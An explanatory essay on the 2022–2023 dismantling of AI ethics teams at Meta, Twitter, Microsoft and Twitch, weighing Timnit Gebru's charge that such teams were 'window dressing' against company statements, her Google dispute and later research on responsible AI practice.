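# Timnit Gebru on the 2022–2023 layoffs of corporate AI ethics teams

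## Which AI ethics teams were cut, and what did the companies say?

Between September 2022 and November 2023, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and Twitch, Amazon's video-streaming service, dismissed or broke up teams that examined the social effects of their own technology. Meanwhile, much of the industry hurried to release generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Timnit Gebru, a critic of the cuts, is a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit. In March 2023 she told the Washington Post that the companies seemed to her to "just want to win the race".

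### What an in-house ethics team does

A technology company employs an in-house ethics team to find and reduce the social harms of its own AI. Companies more often call this a "responsible AI team". The team might test an algorithm for racial bias or work with a product's designers to identify whom it could hurt, and it sometimes has to tell colleagues to slow down.

Some companies also have an office that writes principles, which outsiders easily confuse with an ethics team. Microsoft had both. Its Office of Responsible AI dates from 2019, and Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* lists four functions for it: setting company-wide rules, preparing staff and customers to follow them, reviewing sensitive uses of AI, and working on public policy. The Ethics and Society team worked closer to the products. A former member told the technology newsletter Platformer that colleagues would read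 the office's principles and say "I don't know how this applies". The team showed them how to apply the principles and created rules where none existed. It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause.

Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023 but kept its Office of Responsible AI open. The company could therefore truthfully say that it still employed people to work on responsible AI. It was also true, as current and former employees said in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, that no dedicated team remained to tie the company's AI principles to product design.

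### Meta and Twitter, autumn 2022

In September 2022, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team. Margaret Stewart, a vice-president, had set it up in 2018 to help colleagues "proactively surface and address potential harms to society" in everything the company built. It was only loosely an AI ethics team, because its remit covered far more than AI. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, put the team at around two dozen people, including engineers and ethics specialists, while others counted about 20.

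A Meta representative said that most of the team would move to other roles but that the company did not guarantee everyone a job. Six months later, Bove (2023) reported in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* that, according to Meta, most of the team still worked at the company, now directly with product teams. Neither report gives the number who left.

Meta said little about its reasons. A spokesperson said the company was "committed to the team's goals", and Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* (2022) noted that Meta had not explained the change. IT World Canada did report a reason, which was that the spokesperson thought the money for safe and ethical design would do more good in teams devoted to single issues. Meta's finances were also bad. In July it had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its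 chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had warned that teams would shrink. By September its shares had lost more than half their value since January.

Twitter's cut was harsher. Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company at the end of October 2022, and mass layoffs began on the evening of 3 November. Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team, unrelated to the company Meta, was among the first to go. "The entire META team minus one was let go," wrote Kristian Lum, one of its members, in a tweet that Gizmodo (2022) reproduced. The team had 18 people, according to the Washington Post report, so 17 lost their jobs, including its head, Rumman Chowdhury. One former member told Wired, in a remark that Business Insider repeated, "We knew the runway would shut down when the Elon jumbo jet landed". Former members said they had rushed to publish research before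 Musk arrived.

Twitter never specifically explained the META team cut and did not reply to reporters who asked about the team. An email to its roughly 7,500 employees, signed only "Twitter", called the overall layoffs "unfortunately necessary to ensure the company's success moving forward". About half the workforce stood to lose their jobs, and Twitter cut its entire human rights team at the same time.

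Meta laid off 11,000 people that same month, including a 50-person group called Probability. VentureBeat described it as a research team working on machine-learning infrastructure, with specialists in statistical modelling, ranking and chip design, so it does not belong on this list, though some accounts of the period mention it alongside Twitter's team.

Meta cut its Responsible Innovation team and Twitter cut its AI ethics team before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the scramble that ChatGPT set off did not cause either cut. Shrinking revenue at Meta and a new owner at Twitter are more obvious possible causes.

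### Microsoft, October 2022 to March 2023

Microsoft's case is the best documented of the six because Platformer obtained an audio recording of a manager explaining the decision to the people it affected.

The Ethics and Society team was at its largest in 2020, with roughly 30 employees, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven. Platformer gives no headcount for the time in between, so some people may have left before the reorganisation. Most of those who left the team transferred to other parts of Microsoft.

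After the reorganisation, John Montgomery, corporate vice-president of AI, met the team and told them that the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to take OpenAI's latest models, and the ones to follow, and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move elsewhere in the organisation. One employee asked him to reconsider, saying that the team had always worried about Microsoft's effects on society and that the bad effects were significant. "I don't think I will," Montgomery answered, saying the pressures were still the same. When staff asked about the team's future, he assured them that it was not going away but "evolving". He said more of the energy would go into the product teams, and the central hub would hand over some of its abilities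 and responsibilities.

About five months later, Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team after all. The remaining members said there were too few of them to carry out their plans, though they were then working on what was arguably their largest task, the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products. They learned of the decision on 6 March 2023, on a video call they had been told to join at 11:30 a.m. Pacific time for a "business critical update" from Montgomery.

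Microsoft broke up most of the team in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In the recording, a senior manager cites the rush to ship OpenAI's models as the reason. The race had evidently begun by then, at least inside Microsoft, which was OpenAI's partner and a heavy investor in it.

Some reports date the end of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team to January 2023, including the Washington Post's and a Financial Times report of 29 March, preserved as Creatori di Futuro's *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*. The confusion comes from a memo of 18 January. *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity* (Nadella, 2023) announced that Microsoft would cut 10,000 jobs. Some employees would hear that day and the rest "through the end of FY23 Q3", a financial quarter that ended on 31 March. The Ethics and Society jobs were among the 10,000, but the team heard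 in March.

In his memo, Nadella attributed the general layoffs to more careful spending by customers and to Microsoft's plan to shift money and talent towards areas of long-term growth, including AI, which he called "the next major wave of computing". Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw addressed the ethics team cuts separately. He told the Washington Post that fewer than ten people had lost their jobs, that some former members now worked in Microsoft's other responsible AI groups, and that "hundreds of people" across the company dealt with these issues.

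Natasha Crampton, who runs the Office of Responsible AI, wrote on 1 May in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that winding down the rest of the team had "affected seven people". She said nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. For the others, it was one core part of a job in engineering, policy, research or sales. The employees were spread across the company, not all in the Office of Responsible AI as the Financial Times had reported. A year later Microsoft's count had risen to 400, more than half of them full time, according to Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), which is sceptical of how much such totals mean.

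Crampton said Microsoft had learned that a single team could not do the job. The company had therefore copied its approach to privacy and security, placing responsible AI staff in every main business group. In 2022 it had moved members of Ethics and Society into user research and design teams and invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models.

Montgomery's explanation was slightly different. He also spoke of moving the work into product teams, but he gave speed as the reason, and he was speaking privately to the affected staff. His account is therefore the better evidence about the October reorganisation, but it does not settle why the remaining team was cut in March. Platformer quotes no reason from the second call, and by then Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs, which might have been enough to eliminate a group of seven even without competition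 over AI.

### Twitch and Google, early 2023

On 20 March, two weeks after the Microsoft call, Twitch's chief executive, Clancy (2023), announced in *An update about our workforce* that the company was laying off just over 400 people. He blamed the economy and said that growth in users and revenue had "not kept pace with our expectations". The post does not mention AI or ethics. The layoffs, from a workforce of about 2,500, included the members of a responsible AI team that Twitch had set up the year before to examine its recommendation algorithms, which streamers had accused of bias. The Washington Post called them a "handful", and nobody has given a more exact number. Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023), citing former employees, reported that Twitch also laid off about 15 per cent of the staff who monitored abusive or illegal behaviour.

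Anonymous sources gave different accounts of what happened to the team's work. A person familiar with the move told the Financial Times that Twitch had made every team working on AI products accountable for bias. A former member of the ethics team told the Washington Post that colleagues who had handled the subject alongside their other duties now worked on different topics. Both accounts could be true if Twitch assigned the responsibility but removed the people who knew how to meet it. Twitch declined to comment and referred reporters to Clancy's post.

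The evidence of cuts at Google is thin and should not carry much weight in any argument about the layoffs. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that some employees with ethical AI duties were among the more than 12,000 people laid off by Google's parent, Alphabet. Google would not say how many, and called responsible AI a "top priority". A spokesperson told Bove, "These claims are inaccurate," but did not specify which claims. There is also no starting headcount to measure a cut against. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reported that Google declined to give headcounts when asked in June 2022 about the promised expansion. Alex Hanna, who had left the Ethical AI team that February to join Gebru's institute, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened", but she was hardly a neutral source.

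### Meta's Responsible AI team, November 2023

Meta also had a Responsible AI team, which was separate from Responsible Innovation. It survived the September 2022 cut, though Meta had folded it into a group called Social Impact that summer. In March 2023 the team's director, Esteban Arcaute, assured Bove that responsible AI "continues to be a priority at Meta". The team had started with 30 people in 2020, grown to nearly 40 and shrunk to an estimated 25 by the autumn of 2023, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*. The article summarizes Business Insider's reporting and was produced partly with AI tools, so its numbers are best treated as rough.

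On 18 November 2023 the news site The Information, citing an internal post, reported that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team. Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023) reports that a spokesperson confirmed this. Most members went to the Generative AI division, which Meta had formed in February to build products that produce text and images, and some went to AI infrastructure. The spokesperson said that they would continue to support responsible AI. The Decoder's *Meta's responsible AI team disbanded to strengthen generative AI and infrastructure units* quotes Meta's Jon Carvill as saying that the changes would let the company "better scale to meet our future needs". Neither report mentions dismissals. The link to generative AI is more direct here than in any other case, because Meta moved most of the team into the division that was building it.

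### Dismissed or reassigned

Few people on these teams are known to have lost their jobs. Twitter cut 17, Microsoft seven and Twitch a handful, perhaps 30 in all. That count excludes an unknown number at Meta who found no new post in 2022, and any losses at Google. In March 2023 the Financial Times put the total "in the dozens", against tens of thousands of layoffs across the industry. A larger group, including most of both Meta teams and most of Microsoft's, lost their team but kept a job at the same company.

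Being reassigned rather than laid off makes an enormous difference to the employees, but the effect on their work is harder to judge. A specialist inside a product team may have more influence on the design than one in a separate group, or may just end up reporting to a manager who has to meet a launch date. Chowdhury, whom Twitter had dismissed, told the Washington Post that bringing ethics work closer to product development could have advantages if companies such as Microsoft and Meta were serious about it.

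## What did Gebru say about the cuts, and why?

Gebru published very little about the layoffs. Her known comments come from a single Washington Post article, published on 30 March 2023, which covered the cuts at Twitch, Twitter and Microsoft together. She said the companies want to win the race and treat anyone doing anything else as useless. The Post also reported that she had come to see internal ethics efforts as "window dressing". It quoted only those two words, so it is unclear whether she meant every such team or mainly the kind she had worked in. She appears to have made no separate statement on the Microsoft team or on Twitter's.

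Two other interviews from that spring help explain her view, although neither is about the layoffs. In the Ford Foundation's *Making AI systems more just with Hilary Pennington and Dr. Timnit Gebru*, a conversation from March 2023, she said that, as far as she knew, Google had hired her to warn researchers and the public about the harms of AI systems, which was exactly what she was doing when it fired her. Losing the job made it clear to her that she "couldn't really do that kind of work in a setting like Google".

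In May she told the Guardian (2023) that AI was "a gold rush". She had learned from her exit from Google that a company intent on developing the technology does not want "someone like me who's going to get in your way", and that without external pressure "companies are not just going to self-regulate". Pringle (2023), in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*, repeated the last remark the same day, but presented it as a contribution to the debate over regulating AI rather than a lesson from her own dispute, as it had been in the original interview.

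These interviews plausibly show the thinking behind what she told the Post, since she gave all three within about three months, but she did not make the connection herself. Platformer, reporting on the Microsoft cut, cited her exit from Google as an earlier case of friction between a company and the people it pays to say "slow down". It added that such people may also document risks that could cause the company legal trouble if they came out in a court case.

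### The Stochastic Parrots dispute

In September 2020, about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two of the company's responsible AI teams attended, but nobody had invited Gebru's team, according to Simonite (2021) in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. That month Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they decided to write a paper on the models' risks. A graduate student and four of Gebru's Google colleagues joined them. One of those colleagues was Margaret Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with Gebru.

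The result was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which gathered earlier findings on the energy needed to train large language models and on the difficulty of documenting bias in the huge collections of text used to train them. It contained no new experiments. It mentioned BERT, a model Google had built into its search engine, more than a dozen times. An academic who saw the submitted paper called it "middle of the road".

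Gebru told Google's communications department about the project, and in October she told Jeff Dean, the head of research, who replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

On the Thursday before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, called Gebru into a video meeting and ordered her to retract the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues. She had until 27 November, about a week. Kacholia gave the written objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and told him to read them to her but not give her a copy. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had engineered its own uses of the models to avoid the problems. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm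 that she had withdrawn it or removed the names.

Gebru sent two emails on Tuesday, 1 December. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team could cope. The other email went to a mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI lab, and is printed in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. In it she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because "there is zero accountability", and described the order to retract the paper as silencing marginalised voices.

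Kacholia turned down the deal the next day. She wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects" and that parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

### Fired or resigned

Gebru says that Google fired her. In a tweet that NDTV reproduced, she wrote that Dean had fired her over her email to the mailing list. In 2026, her profile on the social network Mastodon still included the words "fired from Google". Google maintains that she resigned. Dean told staff that she had set conditions for staying, and that "we accept and respect her decision to resign".

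Gebru and Google largely agree on the events. Gebru offered to leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions. Google refused them and ended her employment immediately, citing her conduct as a reason not to wait. "Fired" seems the better word, though her offer gives Google some basis for saying she resigned.

Dean and Gebru disagree more about the paper. Dean wrote that reviewers had received it a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it fell below Google's standard because it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that the paper had 128 citations and that she had sent it to many of the people it cited. In her email to colleagues, she said that Google's public relations and policy staff had known of the plan before she started writing. Both could be right about the timing, since telling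 the press office about a planned paper is different from submitting a finished draft for review.

Dean's complaint about quality is harder to accept as a reason for retraction. Researchers normally fix missing citations by adding them, and Gebru had asked what to change. The conference later accepted the paper.

Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why. One Google employee who knew the review process said that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". Others suspected a turf war with responsible AI groups that had closer ties to the product teams. Gebru had also clashed with managers for two years over the treatment of women and Black employees, and some colleagues found her confrontational. When Fortune (2023) recalled her firing, it mentioned her criticism of Google's stance on diversity but not the paper, and added that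 Google disputed the claim. Google said it kept the feedback from her because managers feared she would spread it around the company.

Gebru's accounts also differ in emphasis. In her tweet she blamed the email, she told the Ford Foundation that the paper had led to her firing, and her profile cites both the paper and her complaints about discrimination. Two weeks after leaving, she told MIT Technology Review that she did not think the outcome was "just about this paper". These statements are compatible, but they make her case a less clear example than it first appears. If Google removed her because her research threatened its search business, the problem is specific to ethics research, but if it mainly wanted to be rid of an employee who criticised management in front of hundreds of colleagues, the same could have happened in any department.

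### The argument in steps

Gebru at first believed the work was possible. When she joined Google in 2018, she hoped to "carve out a small piece" of the company that would be safe for people in marginalised groups, and she argued with a friend who said Google would never change. Her team grew to about 12 people and won funding to hire social scientists, and until the dispute she thought they were "inching forward". By mid-2021 she had told Simonite that her friend was right.

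Later that year she drew a general lesson at EmTech MIT, a technology conference. Brown, in *Ex-Google researcher*, quotes her as saying that "the moment you push a little hard, you're out". She added that those who survive may do so because they are not poking at "a thing that they find super important". She also said that once a company censors research, the papers it does release "end up being more like propaganda".

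She has never set out the argument formally. Put together from her remarks between 2020 and 2023, it has four steps:

1. The company controls the team's jobs and decides what its members may publish. Gebru states this from experience. Even before the Stochastic Parrots dispute, she said, Google had "watered down" her team's results after conversations with its public relations and policy staff.
2. Criticism matters most where it threatens an important product. This step is a reconstruction. The closest she comes is her advice to researchers at the MIT event to look for work that will not make the companies happy, "because that means you're doing the right thing".
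3. On those products, the company also has the most reason to suppress the criticism or remove the critic. Gebru states part of this. She says that people who push hard are soon out, and that those in power may have "no incentive whatsoever" to change anything. The comparison between important products and minor ones is mostly a reconstruction, though her phrase "super important" points that way.
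4. A team therefore survives by avoiding those subjects. She states this too, with a "maybe".

If all four steps hold, a long-lived ethics team makes its employer look responsible without affecting the products that matter most. "Window dressing" is a fair name for that. Gebru's 2023 criticism repeated an idea from December 2020, when she borrowed Mitchell's phrase "fig leaf" for research that covers up a problem and changes nothing, and called it "very dangerous".

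Gebru said that other teams at Google flooded hers with requests for help, and that some senior people in its cloud business were very supportive. She attributed the trouble to a few vice-presidents who did not respect the team's expertise, though even a few can be enough if they have the power to stop a paper. Her argument does not depend on ethics staff being insincere or on everyone else in the company being hostile.

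She also had a simpler complaint, which the four steps do not cover. A colleague from Morocco, whom she had hired shortly before she left, tried to alert Google to abuses of social media in his country. Gebru told the Guardian that one case involved a popular YouTube channel run by the government's intelligence arm to harass journalists and dissidents. She said that YouTube did nothing. Google told the newspaper that it would need to review the content to determine whether the channel broke its rules. In an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Gebru asked how anyone can talk about ethics when a company can simply say, "Sorry, I don't care about Morocco." In her telling, Google had no need to censor this warning because it could ignore it. Ignoring an in-house team's advice makes the team window dressing in a more literal sense, and may be more common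 than censoring it.

### Applying the argument to the layoffs

Gebru did not apply this reasoning to the 2022–2023 cuts step by step, so this is also a reconstruction. Once companies were racing to release generative AI, large language models became some of their most important products. A team that questioned those models, or took time to examine them, became a greater obstacle to the company. On this reading, a company could tolerate an ethics team for years and then remove it, even though the team had not changed its behaviour, because the company's plans now involved the technology the team studied. Microsoft is the clearest possible example, since the last members of its Ethics and Society team were working on the risks of OpenAI's models when they lost their jobs. Control over publication matters less there than it did at Google, because the team mainly advised product designers.

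Her remarks are in tension. Someone who gets "in your way" has an effect, while window dressing has none, and it is not obvious why a company would bother to remove something harmless. The change of plans just described is one possible explanation. Another is that a company short of money, or no longer worried about looking careful, stops paying for an ethics team it kept for appearances. That explanation involves no fear of criticism, and from outside it would look like ordinary cost-cutting.

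"Window dressing" also sounds more final than her longer statements. In 2020 she told MIT Technology Review that she did not think technology companies should go without ethics research, and she hoped that legal protection and outside oversight would let such researchers stay. A year later, according to Brown, she still did not argue against working for the large companies. Her view may have hardened by 2023, but two quoted words are weak evidence of that. In a 2026 interview, Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru*, she criticized the whole field, calling AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy".

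Gebru's argument is weakest on the teams that survive. If a company dismisses its ethics team, that supports her, and if the team survives, she can say that it must have avoided anything important. On this reading, no outcome could count against her. Her "maybe" leaves room for a more modest claim, that survival under these conditions is poor evidence of influence. A team that forced a costly change to a major product, and kept both its staff and its freedom to publish, would be a counterexample to that claim.

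## Does the evidence support her judgement of in-house ethics work?

Gebru's remarks to the Washington Post contain two claims, that a race caused the cuts and that the teams were window dressing. The first has to be checked against each company's reasons for the cuts, and the second against what the teams did while they existed. They need separate evidence because a company could close a useful team to win a race, or a useless one to save money.

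### Did a race cause the cuts?

Commercial pressure probably did outweigh ethics work at Microsoft, at least in October 2022. Montgomery told the Ethics and Society team as much on the recording, and outsiders rarely get better evidence of a company's motives. Team members gave Platformer a similar account, saying that Microsoft's leaders lost interest in the long-term thinking the team specialised in as the company tried to ship AI tools faster than its rivals. Microsoft also had a lot of money at stake. When it relaunched its search engine, Bing, with OpenAI's technology, it told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

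Twitter fits the claim badly. It had no generative AI product to rush out, and Musk went on to cut three-quarters of the workforce. Cuts that deep would have removed most of the company's ethics specialists whatever he thought of their work. The META team lost a much larger share of its members than the company as a whole, so the new management evidently thought it easier to spare than most teams, but that isn't evidence of a race to release AI products.

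The Twitch layoffs partly fit Gebru's account. Twitch laid off about one employee in six but every member of its responsible AI team, which is consistent with her complaint that companies treat such people as useless. However, Clancy blamed the economy, Twitch was not racing to release a chatbot, and the team's work on recommendation algorithms had little to do with that race. Of Meta's two cases, only the second, in November 2023, has a clear link to generative AI.

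The proportions laid off at Twitter and Twitch suggest that ethics teams fared worse than their colleagues. But reporters wrote about these teams because they had lost their jobs, and teams that stayed intact made no news. The known cases therefore cannot show how ethics teams fared in general.

Many accounts at the time gave financial reasons for the layoffs. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* described them as cost-cutting in response to economic uncertainty and unhappy stakeholders. That competes with the race as an explanation, but it does not contradict Gebru's view of the teams. In the Post's paraphrase, she thought companies were quick to drop ethics efforts when those were inconvenient "or when they're cutting costs".

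A race can also weaken ethics work without layoffs. Current and former employees of Facebook and Google told the Post that the success of tools like ChatGPT had made their leaders afraid of falling behind. The Post reported that companies were now moving faster, where they had once moved cautiously and taken feedback from internal teams that asked awkward questions about new products.

### The Bing Image Creator memo

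The best-documented work by Microsoft's Ethics and Society team is a 2022 memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written prompts. In tests, a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team warned that this could harm artists, whose complaints could damage Microsoft's brand. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms, which gave users full ownership of the images they made, and thought that few artists had probably agreed to let their work be used as training data.

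The memo proposed that Microsoft either block prompts that named living artists or build a marketplace where a search for an artist's name would bring up that artist's own work for sale. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft said that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI team. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft made smaller changes than the team wanted, but Platformer's report does not specify any changes.

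Microsoft later allowed living artists to report their names so that it would limit the creation of images associated with them. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access* found the offer in one sentence of the tool's FAQ. The offer is weaker than the block the team had proposed, because artists have to know about the tool and ask, and because limiting images is less than banning them. By November 2023, after a craze for fake Disney film posters featuring users' dogs, Microsoft was extending the offer to celebrities and organisations, according to a statement to the Financial Times quoted in Boing Boing's *Microsoft's Bing can't stop people from generating Mickey Mouse* (2023). The opt-out may be a weaker version of the team's idea, but no public evidence connects it to the memo.

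The case supports Gebru less clearly than it seems to. The team found a real problem before launch and described it accurately, which is what a company should want, but it could not make anyone act on its findings. If Microsoft's account is right, the memo led to small changes in the product, and "window dressing" is too strong. If Microsoft changed nothing of substance, the phrase describes the team's effect well, though not the quality of its work.

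### What Twitter's META team published

Twitter's META team left a much better public record. Twitter's software cropped photos for previews. It scored each part of a picture by how likely people were to look at it, then centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In autumn 2020, users complained that the crops favoured light-skinned faces over dark-skinned ones and sometimes showed women's bodies instead of their heads.

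Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, tested the system on racial and gender groups and found systematic disparities. These arose partly because the system chose a single point to crop around, so a face that scored even slightly higher than another got the whole crop. The three researchers, all Twitter employees, recommended dropping this kind of cropping and giving users more control. They also argued that statistical tests of fairness could not capture everything wrong with it, because a crop can demean someone even if the errors fall evenly. Twitter began showing standard photos uncropped in its phone apps in May 2021, the month the paper appeared. But it had promised changes the previous autumn, after the complaints, so it is hard to say how much credit the researchers deserve.

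The team then ran one of the first "bias bounty" contests, offering prizes to outsiders who found other problems in the cropping algorithm. In October 2021 it published a more awkward finding, that Twitter promoted right-leaning news sources more than left-leaning ones. WIRED's *Elon Musk Has Fired Twitter's 'Ethical AI' Team* quoted Ali Alkhatib, then director of the Center for Applied Data Ethics at the University of San Francisco, who had taught the team's work in his classes. He praised the team but criticized the rest of the industry: "There aren't many corporate ethics teams worth taking seriously."

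This record counts against Gebru's argument that a team survives by keeping away from anything important. The ranking of posts was about as important as anything at Twitter. The META team published evidence of political bias in it and carried on for another year, until the company changed hands. This is only a partial counterexample, because nobody has shown that the team forced a costly change to the ranking. Mark Riedl, who studies AI at Georgia Tech, told WIRED that the team's impact inside Twitter was "hard to discern from the outside".

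Musk's decision shows that the team depended on whoever ran the company. Twitter's earlier managers had let it publish, and a new owner could end that in an evening. But an owner might close a team because it had no effect, because it had too much, or because he was cutting half the company, and outsiders can't tell which reason applied. The closure is therefore poor evidence about what the team achieved. Other researchers can still use its papers, which have improved the understanding of photo cropping.

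### Inside the companies, around 2022

Two teams are a small sample to generalise from. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They had approached more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or on the advice of company lawyers.

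The interviewees mostly found their colleagues friendly. Their difficulty was that senior managers had not given them the authority or resources to insist on anything, and three features of company life got in the way:

- **Launches.** Product managers controlled the time and money. They often brought in the ethics staff only after a model had been trained, when large changes would delay the release.
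- **Metrics.** Companies rewarded employees for revenue or user numbers, and nobody had an agreed measure of fairness to put beside them.
- **Reorganisations.** Ethics staff relied on personal relationships, which each reshuffle broke. One intern had three bosses in three months.

A director at a large company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical issues "rarely surface" there, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. Six people are far too few to generalise from, but the result is odd if the teams were supposed to be shaping products.

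Ali and colleagues explain this as "decoupling", a term from organisational sociology for a gap between an organisation's official policy and its practice, or between its practice and the results. They reject the charge of "ethics washing", or window dressing, as "overly simplistic". Their interviewees did sometimes get products changed, by finding allies or by persuading a product team that the fix was in its own interest. Their success depended heavily on who happened to be on the product team. The study cannot show how often they succeeded, and people with more to lose may have been more likely to refuse an interview.

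The interviewees largely agreed with Gebru about personal risk. Many cited her exit from Google as evidence of what can happen to people from marginalised backgrounds who speak up. One man had started a company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and saw nothing there to protect him.

### The business case for ethics

Rumman Chowdhury, who led the META team, explained the cuts more simply than Gebru did. AI ethics, she told the Post, is "seen as a cost center, not a revenue center". She thought smart companies knew that neglecting it would cost them in the long run, but that many were thinking only of the short term. Companies could cut an ethics team for this reason even if they didn't fear what it might find.

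The interviews partly support Chowdhury's view that ethics work could benefit from moving closer to product development, since ethics workers had their best results when they joined a project at the design stage. Gebru has not replied to Chowdhury directly, but her argument suggests that a specialist inside a product team, working for the person responsible for the launch, will find it easiest to raise problems that do not threaten it. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would defend the team for "getting in the way of somebody's product launch", which is very close to Gebru's phrase. So integration probably helps with ordinary faults but does little when the right advice is to delay or cancel the launch.

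The former Twitch employee who spoke to the Post went further than Chowdhury. This person said that ethics researchers who stay inside companies need to show employers that listening to them will avoid trouble and make more money, and that they should avoid looking like gatekeepers. Some people already work this way. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" at work, and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product.

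This may not be enough, for two reasons. First, the financial proof can be impossible to find. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that the company would lose more money by letting harmful material spread than by slowing it down, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Second, a good business case can still fail. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team wrote about brand damage and bad publicity, as the Twitch employee would advise, but its members say it got neither of its remedies.

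Gebru's complaint about Morocco raises a deeper problem. Some harms cost the company almost nothing because the people who suffer them are poor, few or far away, and no honest business case will protect those people. Her argument is the stronger one here. But the Twitch employee was advising people who intend to stay, and an appeal to profit may be the only argument their managers will listen to.

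### Research since the cuts

Conditions have changed since the 2022 interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, the latest from August 2025. In studies from before 2023, a few enthusiasts improvised most checks for bias, often after a public embarrassment. One group of workers had orders to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for problems. Studies since 2023 describe specialised jobs, established testing procedures and routine documentation, which in some companies counts towards an employee's performance targets. Vaast, whose study is among the 161, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

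This finding is evidence against the expectation that the layoffs would end ethics work in companies, but it is weaker evidence against the charge of window dressing. Deng and colleagues also found that training was limited and support from management uneven. Companies in finance, recruitment and healthcare often made fairness testing a formal requirement to signal commitment but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it, which is window dressing in the strict sense.

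Most of the review's evidence is what practitioners report about their own work. Of its 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. People who lost their jobs in 2022 and 2023 may be missing from the later samples. More testing and paperwork may not reduce harm. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has an interest in the answer, though that does not make them wrong.

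Published research is less encouraging. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, judged the companies' work on the subject to be shallow and narrow. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4 per cent of corporate papers dealt with high-risk uses of generative AI, compared with 6 per cent of academic papers. University researchers don't answer to product managers, yet they neglected these uses almost as much, so corporate control cannot be the whole explanation.

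### Microsoft in 2026

The additional members who brought Microsoft's responsible AI team to 400 included existing employees as well as new hires, according to The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024). The section on people and processes in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), published in September, gives no headcount. It says that senior executives sit on a Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly, and that "champions" in each product group help colleagues follow the company's rules. Kevin Scott is one of the council's two leaders. When Montgomery broke up most of the Ethics and Society team, he cited pressure from Scott to move quickly.

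Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and its partners reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, and more than 450 "sensitive uses", such as systems that could affect someone's access to healthcare. This is far more work than seven people could have done, and some of it evidently reaches the products. For example, Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails for its user, has to get the user's approval first unless the original instructions already gave it. Microsoft also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. But the review totals don't show how many products the reviewers delayed or stopped.

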